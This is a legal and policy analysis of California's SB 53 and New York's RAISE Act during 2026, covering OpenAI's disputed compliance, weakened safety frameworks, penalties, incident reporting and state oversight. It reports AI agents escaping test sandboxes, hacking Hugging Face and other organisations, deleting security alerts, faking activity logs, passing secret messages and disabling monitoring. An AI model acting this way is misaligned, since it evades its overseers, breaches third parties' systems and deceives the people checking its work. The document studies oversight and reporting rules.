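Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

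The dispute is about one row of a table that OpenAI published in April 2025. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) "for large-scale internal deployment". The column beside it, which explains the risk, describes models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The framework therefore leaves some doubt about whether autonomy is a condition of the requirement or only part of the reason for it.

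OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in testing and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

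The critics have the better reading. The column that lists what OpenAI must do includes a condition about the scale of internal use but none about autonomy, which OpenAI could easily have added. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would address is the one involving autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, but the remark is too brief to show whether the analysis also treats autonomy as necessary.

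If the requirement applied, OpenAI probably didn't meet it. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote in the system card that this didn't prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. That statement would be strong evidence for an attorney general, so the case would depend almost entirely on what the framework required.

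Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its evidence on autonomy is mixed. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. But when Irregular, an outside security company, tested its ability to plan and carry out attacks in several stages, the model solved none of the challenges.

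OpenAI also treated uncertainty about two capabilities differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy although it had no good way to measure it. A rule for inconclusive results, like the one for weapons in Anthropic's 2025 policy, would have settled much of the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex.

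OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level and classified it there as a precaution. If a cautious classification brings legal duties, strict enforcement would give companies a reason to wait for proof.

OpenAI might also have argued that the Preparedness Framework wasn't its statutory framework, since the duty to comply doesn't cover every safety document a company writes. That defence would have been risky in February 2026, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. If the Preparedness Framework didn't count, OpenAI might have had no statutory framework, which would have been a different violation.

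### Changing the promise

A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can break it, reinterpret it or rewrite it, and only breaking it is clearly a violation. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification that a developer must publish when it weakens its framework, so "our competitors do not do this" would probably be enough if it were the real reason.

A developer that skips a promised test on 1 March has broken the framework in force that day, even if it deletes the promise on 5 March. If it had deleted the promise before skipping the test, it would not have broken the framework.

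A developer also has 30 days to publish a change, so it could delete the promise on 1 March, skip the test on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. Until then, the public would be reading a promise that the company no longer considered binding. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds a company until it publishes another, but the text of SB 53 doesn't settle this.

Anthropic's experience shows that a company can also get around the duty by weakening its framework. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

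But Anthropic's pledge was in its voluntary policy. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) had already named the separate Frontier Compliance Framework as the company's document for SB 53. On that basis, dropping the pledge did not violate SB 53 or require Anthropic to publish its reasons.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's legal compliance framework changed too. Anthropic's summary of the framework doesn't mention a pause, and the pledge may never have been in it. If it was, the company is still bound by the pledge unless it has published a weaker version with a justification.

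Anthropic claimed in the same post that SB 53 ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true only of commitments in the statutory framework. Anthropic changed its voluntary policy publicly two months later, but it did so under its own practice of publishing new versions.

An attorney general could try to enforce the voluntary policy as well. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy rather well, and no clause lets a company choose which of its documents counts. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only "a" framework, which the company has published. Anthropic's position seems stronger, partly because penalizing companies for breaking voluntary promises would discourage them from making any. The ban on false statements does cover the voluntary policy, however. If Anthropic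 wrote there that it runs a test it doesn't run, that could be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's two documents show how much can depend on this choice. The cybersecurity tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's descriptions of the High and Critical levels almost word for word. But the Preparedness Framework attaches specific safeguards to each level, and the newer document attaches none to its tiers. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer document describes the same abilities in its third tier but does not mention a halt. It offers "appropriate" mitigations, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable.

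This difference mattered in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have met the Critical criteria, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so too. If they were right, OpenAI's commitment to halt development should have applied. But two months earlier, OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document, so the attorney general would have had to show that the commitment in the older document was still legally binding. OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" somewhat supports that argument, though perhaps not enough. A new case like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would face the same problem.

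### What a breach could cost

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could publicise its allegation but could not sue OpenAI under SB 53. The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, doesn't mention a court order to stop a release or make a company run a missing test.

The $1 million maximum penalty is small for any company that SB 53 covers. A developer just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold earns that much in about 17 and a half hours, and one with $20 billion in revenue earns it in 26 minutes. To take 1% of the larger company's annual revenue, the state would have to prove 200 violations and win the maximum for each.

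Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on a violation's severity and duration, but SB 53 mentions only severity. The penalty for a long breach could therefore exceed the $1 million maximum only if a court counted it as several violations. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the attorney general might have claimed one violation for deploying the model internally without the safeguards, or one for each day that staff used it. For a single month, the maximum penalty could have been $1 million under the first count or $30 million under the second.

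A lawsuit could hurt a company beyond the fine. The company might have to hand over test results and internal messages, and a judgment that it had broken its own safety promises would worry customers and staff more than the fine would. These harms are a better deterrent than the fine, but only if the state brings a case or companies believe that it might.

### Enforcement so far

Responding to the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, a representative of the California attorney general's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. An investigation could therefore have begun without the public knowing. The public would be much more likely to learn of a contested penalty, because the state can recover one only through a civil lawsuit.

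That statement is the only documented official response to the allegation. It isn't established whether the state took any formal step under SB 53 between then and December 2026, so the law shouldn't be treated as either enforced or abandoned. The lack of a confirmed case also doesn't show that OpenAI was in the right, since prosecutors may decline a case because the law's wording is too uncertain or the penalty too small to justify the work.

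New York's requirement for detail could make breaches easier to prove once its law takes effect, because a detailed description leaves less room to argue about what the company meant. If a developer uses one framework for both states, California's attorney general would also have clearer wording to enforce.

### Other ways to hold a company to its word

SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and some of them don't depend on which document a company has chosen as its framework. The most obvious is consumer-protection law, which lets states sue businesses for deceptive practices. A company that advertised a safety test it never ran could be liable even if the test appeared only in a voluntary policy. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT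 using deceptive practices while safety warnings were disregarded. That suit is about a consumer product, so it won't necessarily show whether a safety framework can support such a claim.

A framework would be a harder case. A court would ask whether the statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and few people read a safety framework before they subscribe to a chatbot. A company that sincerely intended to keep a promise and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone. Vague wording would be a problem here too, because it is hard to show that a promise to take "appropriate" measures was false.

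California's Unfair Competition Law might offer a more direct route, since it bans unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones. A customer who lost money because a company broke SB 53 might be able to sue by arguing that the violation was an unlawful practice. The company would object that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, and courts would have to decide whether that restriction covers only SB 53's own penalty.

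Other states can also put pressure on AI companies without a law like SB 53. In August 2026, Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). None of them can enforce SB 53, but each has its own consumer-protection law.

Securities law protects investors from false statements that matter to their decisions. If a company falsely told investors that it followed its framework, and its shares fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for their losses. SB 53 doesn't count a fall in share price when it measures the damage from a catastrophe, so securities law would cover a loss that SB 53 leaves out. But investors usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, which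 the attorney general doesn't have to prove under SB 53. Courts also tend to treat general statements about taking safety seriously as too vague for any investor to rely on.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have another source of power over OpenAI. The company needed their agreement to restructure its business, which a non-profit had controlled. In September 2025, while they were reviewing the plan, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that both offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

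The two offices obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed the restructuring closely. The most important, in the group's view, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI can't rewrite these agreements on its own, though it can rewrite its framework. But a promise to benefit humanity is even vaguer than a promise to take appropriate measures, and a court would struggle to say which release decisions had broken it. The agreements would be most useful if records showed that directors had put profit ahead of safety. They don't apply to any other developer.

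## Whether the reporting rules catch serious incidents

California's attorney general can act only on failures he learns about, and under SB 53 the state learns of serious model failures mainly through the critical safety incident reports that companies must file. This requirement was first seriously tested in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) left the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

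Cal OES did not think the law required a report. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident in the law, but whether the hack fits the remaining kind is much less clear.

### Injury and catastrophe

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is reportable only if someone dies or is hurt. No one is reported to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so this category doesn't apply, regardless of what the agents accessed.

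Loss of control has the same condition. SB 53 doesn't define the term, but agents that leave a closed environment and attack another company seem to be a clear case. Cleanup costs at Hugging Face might have met the condition under the July 2025 version of the bill, before the legislature removed financial damage from this category.

A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk surprisingly well, since the definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the harm fell far short of the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe the financial harm as limited. The argument that the risk of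 an autonomous cyberattack did materialise, and that any harm from it should count, is strained because the statute covers a risk of mass injury or enormous damage, and neither happened.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The last category does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

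When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete the task. The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, when METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs misled OpenAI, which was checking them. The agents' use of stolen passwords is weaker evidence because it deceived Hugging Face, and the category covers only deception of the developer.

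Snow spoke before METR's report came out. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it doesn't address whether the faked logs made this incident reportable.

Arnold and Llerena expect the requirement of increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk a little, and a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. The state would have a reasonable reply, because SB 53 doesn't specify the baseline for the increase. Although the attack didn't make the models more capable, it was strong evidence that the risk was higher than people had believed. OpenAI itself called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

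The case for reporting was therefore stronger than Snow's answer suggests, though OpenAI would have had a defensible argument for not filing. Cal OES's view isn't binding, since SB 53 gives the office no power to interpret the definition, but a company sued for failing to report could still cite that view.

### Does the law exclude evaluations?

In the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, the exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

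The exclusion has a sensible purpose. A tester might give a model a chance to switch off its monitor, then ask whether it did, to see if it will lie. A developer that had to report every lie found this way would have a reason to run fewer such tests.

OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED points out that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. OpenAI could argue that deceit is a normal part of hacking, so a hacking test elicits it by design. But as far as is known, the test was not designed to make the models deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

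An earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model is a better example of what the exclusion covers. A researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. It did so, and then also reached the wider internet. Because the researcher had asked for the escape, the exclusion would probably cover any deception the model used to get out, but it might not cover any used to reach the wider internet.

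This distinction matters because companies often evaluate their most capable models with some safeguards switched off, so a law that excluded every evaluation would miss some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. KQED also wrote that developers must report only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold similarly. Both omit the deception category, the only one that could have covered the Hugging Face attack.

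### The other incidents of 2026

Other developers' models have also got into outside organisations' systems, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar breakout, and AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that a Google model also entered another company's systems during tests.

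More incidents at OpenAI came to light. Its agents hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report that Mission Local cites. California's later complaint against OpenAI alleges that its models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category could cover them. The public accounts describe models entering other people's systems, but that counts only if the model deceived its developer. The rules would not cover a model that broke into a bank while its developer watched, unless the break-in injured someone or caused enormous damage.

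A disclosure OpenAI made in early October comes closer to the definition. The company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing an alert so that nobody learns what happened looks a lot like deception, and ordinary internal use is not an evaluation. But the article describes the agents as "able to" do this, which leaves some uncertainty about how often they did it and why. OpenAI could also deny that this behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

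| Incident | Known injury or catastrophe | Known deception of the developer | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | None | Faked activity logs | Arguable; Cal OES says no |
| OpenAI: German website | None | None | Probably not |
| OpenAI: Australian government data | None | None | Probably not |
| OpenAI: agents that could disable monitoring | None | Possibly | Arguable |
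| Anthropic: three organisations | None | None | Probably not |
| Meta and Google: outside systems | None | None | Probably not |

The table relies on what the companies, journalists and the state have made public. The reports are confidential, so a developer may have reported one of these incidents without the public knowing.

### Would New York's law have caught them?

New York's law would not have applied in 2026, but its wording would have led to much the same result. Arnold and Llerena say that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York's shorter deadline applies only to reportable events.

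New York's reasonable-belief rule could help a little in doubtful cases, but a developer that found faked logs could still argue that they didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's larger advantage is that DIGIT can write rules. It could probably require developers to report intrusions into other organisations' systems without new legislation, although it is less clear that it could change the statutory definition.

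Even a mandatory report wouldn't have told either state much, because both laws ask for little more than a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know after the Hugging Face attack:

- how hard the test environment was to escape;
- what instructions and incentives the models had;
- how long OpenAI took to notice the attack and stop it;
- whether there had been earlier warning signs;
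- what safeguards OpenAI would use before it resumed testing.

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July probably gave more information than the law would have required. If the company had learned that day that it was responsible, a report to California would have been due by 5 August. The reporting duty would have mattered more for other breakouts, which companies often disclosed weeks or months later, according to Reuters.

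### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September, he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because several "pathways" could trigger that bill.

He is probably right that more of the facts would have fitted SB 1047. Its final text counted two things as possible safety incidents that did not require deception: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. But an event qualified only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", the bill's term for a catastrophe. OpenAI could have raised the same objection under SB 1047 as under SB 53.

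Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that under SB 1047, California could by now have been working on mandatory audits and measures to prevent losses of control. This is a better argument for the vetoed bill than the claim about reporting, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weaknesses that let the agents out.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter a year after it tried to have its European and federal commitments count as compliance with the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53. In a post on 21 August, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.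 It also called for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

The request addresses a weakness in the reporting rules, because a company can report only what it finds. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and Reuters reports that companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. Without a duty to monitor, a reporting duty gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents. If OpenAI hadn't noticed the German intrusion in May, SB 53's 15-day period wouldn't have started, even if the intrusion had been reportable.

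But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers the Hugging Face attack, and probably the intrusion into Australian government websites. It doesn't obviously cover a model that takes over a public website without reaching confidential information, or one that switches off its own developer's monitoring. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, OpenAI wanted the law to go beyond reporting, and its proposal is mainly about monitoring. A duty to monitor for these events would not by itself require a company to report them to the state.

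SB 53 covers models before release, since the incident form has to state whether the event involved internal use. Some coverage gave the opposite impression. The law does have a smaller gap for unfinished models. If a developer plans a training run of 3×10^26 operations and the model misbehaves after 8×10^25, the model hasn't yet passed the 10^26 threshold, so it probably doesn't count as a frontier model.

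OpenAI had practical reasons to support stricter rules, though these don't make the proposal a bad one. It was already paying for new safeguards that it said brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its competitors bear similar costs. It also needed to repair its reputation.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing rogue behaviour by its models, and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is much broader than the law's reporting duty. It is voluntary, but the attorney general could enforce it if OpenAI made it part of its statutory framework.

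### The case against reporting everything

Cal OES has a point about volume. A state emergency-response office should not have to review every stolen password at an AI company, and many minor reports could obscure a serious one. By late September, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). If five developers each had 100 reportable events in a year, Cal OES would receive almost ten reports a week. A few specialists could read that many but not investigate them all.

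Reporting also takes time away from stopping an incident. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected the work to take months. If each discovery started a new reporting deadline, some of the people doing the search would have to write reports instead.

A broader duty could also discourage companies from searching, as Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning suggests. Two days of that search cost about as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, so a company that cared only about money might choose not to do it.

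These objections are strong against a duty to report every security breach, but the present definition could be changed in other ways. A developer's model breaking into another company is much rarer than an ordinary breach, such as the theft of an employee's laptop, and gives the state far more information about the danger that SB 53 is meant to address. Existing data-breach law isn't a good substitute, because it puts the duty on the company whose data was stolen. Hugging Face could report that someone had broken in, but at first it didn't know that the intruder was OpenAI's software.

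Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring quick reports of the most severe incidents and letting companies cover others in periodic reports. During an emergency, a brief notice would be enough until the company had brought the problem under control. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer that looked hard for problems wouldn't be punished for finding them.

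Their proposed test for what to report is less satisfactory. They favour information that is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or reveals a failure of safety or security. The goal is sensible, but a company could argue about what it had expected almost as easily as it can now argue about deception. A rule based on a visible fact, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, would be easier to apply. Singer and colleagues treat the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk, and it will matter more as the state makes more events reportable.

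### What had changed by December 2026

Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint's two claims are public nuisance and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, through misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems. Neither is a claim for SB 53's civil penalty.

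The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely, which may matter more than the $2,500 penalty it seeks per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

During tests, OpenAI's agents slipped out of its control on more than 80 occasions, a figure that the company itself gave Bonta's office, according to the complaint. Many of these incidents may have been minor. If none hurt anyone or involved deception, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report them. The attorney general could still obtain the figure because he has powers to investigate, which Cal OES lacks under SB 53.

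Legislators had little time to amend the law in 2026, because their session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request. In early September, Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Newsom signed two laws that month that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state registry of them, but neither changed the definition of a reportable incident.

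The most direct proposal to widen the duty came from Newsom. On 18 September he told state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hacks. He also wanted proposals for outside evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks and an emergency shutdown, which the bill he vetoed in 2024 had included. The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, propose safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). The main changes would require legislation.

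At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills when the legislature returned. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, also reports that Anthropic told Newsom in a letter that month that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, which would go well beyond reporting. No amendment to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is known to have passed by December 2026.

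Congress may settle the question first. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the FRONTIER Act has a 72-hour reporting deadline and four triggers for a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. It could therefore catch more incidents than California's law does now. But if the version introduced in July passed before California acted, its limits on state rules might prevent the state from writing a broader definition.

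## Whether the states can check what they are told

California learned from an investigation, not from a report under SB 53, how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Few developers will face such an investigation. For the rest, the states depend on what companies publish and file, on employees who speak up, and on outside auditors.

How much an official can check depends on what she can see. Suppose a developer reports that its new model completed 4 of 15 hacking scenarios, below the 10 that its framework treats as dangerous. From the published summary, she can confirm only that the framework sets that threshold and that the reported score is below it. With the test logs, she could confirm that staff ran all 15 scenarios and counted the results correctly. With the model, she could run the scenarios again. She would need expertise, not more documents, to judge whether the scenarios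 are a good measure of hacking ability.

### What Cal OES can do

Cal OES mainly coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers send it incident reports and internal-use summaries, but for anything else it has to rely on what they publish on their websites. California Assembly staff described the incident-reporting system as a way to have severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

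Cal OES can track events better than it can address them. SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents, question employees, inspect a site or test a model. If a quarterly summary says only that the company assessed its internal use and found the risk acceptable, an official can ask for the assessment, but the company can refuse. Cal OES also can't write a rule requiring fuller summaries.

SB 53 appropriated no money for this work, and it is unclear how many people at Cal OES do it. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, works there and has relevant expertise, but one hire is little evidence of the office's capacity.

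The law also makes it awkward for Cal OES to share some of what it learns. The office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, and another clause restricts those to staff with "a specific need to know". An official who noticed that a summary contradicted the company's framework might therefore hesitate to forward the summary to the attorney general, although the attorney general could still demand the same information from the company.

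Cal OES must anonymise the annual incident reports it starts producing in 2027, which will be hard with so few developers. A sentence about an agent that faked its activity logs while attacking a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI, so the first report may contain little more than the number of incidents. That number would still be useful, because a zero would mean that Cal OES had reviewed no critical safety incident in a year when several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. The report doesn't have to cover the quarterly summaries, so the public may learn nothing about them.

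### What DIGIT can do

New York's office, DIGIT, starts with almost the same documents as Cal OES and has the same basic weakness. None of the ten sections of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives DIGIT a right to inspect a developer or test its models. But DIGIT has more ways to make up for this.

DIGIT's most important power is to add reporting duties by rule. The clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), gives only examples of what DIGIT may ask for, so the office could plausibly require a developer to submit its full test results with each quarterly summary. Officials could then check the summary against the results, but they would still rely on the company's own record of them. DIGIT isn't known to have proposed any such rule by December 2026.

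The fees that large developers must pay under the statute also help fund DIGIT, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. No budget figure for the office is public, but the burden on companies is unlikely to limit its funding much. If DIGIT cost $5 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000, or about 0.08% of revenue for a company that earns $600 million.

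On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, Governor Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director for the Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026). Department of Financial Services staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and Hochul's office promised more full-time hires. Hochul also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT probably couldn't require one by rule, since its express power to add duties concerns information.

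The registration portal that opened in November helps establish who the law covers. DIGIT will also take incident reports through a secure portal, according to Infobae.

New York has also found outside expertise. In January 2026, Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, funded by $25 million from the state and a $30 million gift from donors led by a former student, Tom Secunda (SUNY (2026)). The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, The Paypers reports. This could help the state judge whether a company's tests are any good, which it can't do from documents alone. But the RAISE Act doesn't mention the centre, so its researchers have no legal right to see test logs or use an unreleased model. This makes it much harder for them to judge whether a company has followed its framework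 than to judge the framework itself.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, enforces the RAISE Act. She announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Like her counterpart in California, she can investigate businesses under general laws that predate the AI statutes. Her new unit may matter more than DIGIT's powers if a company refuses to explain itself, but it would need a reason to start asking questions.

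### Who can read the reports

California and New York both keep incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records. California's stated reason is that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, such as a detailed account of how a model switched off its monitoring, which could help someone do the same. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid.

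But the exemption covers whole reports, including parts that would not help an attacker. Journalists and researchers therefore can't compare what a company told the state with what it told the public, or see whether officials asked sensible questions. In other fields, outsiders do much of this checking, as they did with the Toxics Release Inventory.

New York's officials can share the documents among themselves somewhat more freely. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), DIGIT may send other government bodies both incident reports and internal-use summaries, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. Reports stay exempt from public records law after DIGIT passes them on. DIGIT's annual report, which starts in 2028, may include recommended changes to the law and anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.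 The report could therefore describe a pattern in the quarterly summaries, such as several companies testing internal models less often, without naming any company.

### Employees as a check

An employee may know that a test never took place even when a well-written summary hides it. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is therefore one of the few parts of either law that can expose a false filing.

The chapter covers more dangers than the rest of the act, because developers' duties concern frontier models, while a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes. Suppose a tester at such a company finds that a model trained with 8×10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon. The model is below the 10^26 threshold, so the company doesn't have to report anything about it to Cal OES, but SB 53 still protects the tester if she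 warns the attorney general.

A covered employee can report through a state whistleblower hotline. If the company retaliates and she sues, a judge deciding whether to stop the retaliation during the case must consider whether it would frighten other covered employees into silence. If the judge orders the company to stop, an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

The list of people a tester may tell leaves out Cal OES, the office that reviews incidents. A tester who reports a concealed incident there would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

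Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protections and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the removal of contractors among the September amendments. The special protection that remains covers only safety staff.

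SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a legal violation. This includes employees outside the safety teams who report violations of SB 53. A company now violates the act if it skips a test that its framework promises, so an ordinary engineer who reports the skipped test is protected.

This reply answers part of the criticism:

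| Who speaks up | Reports that the company broke SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Protected by SB 53 and the general law | Protected by SB 53 |
| Other employee | Protected by the general law | Not clearly protected |
| Contractor | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

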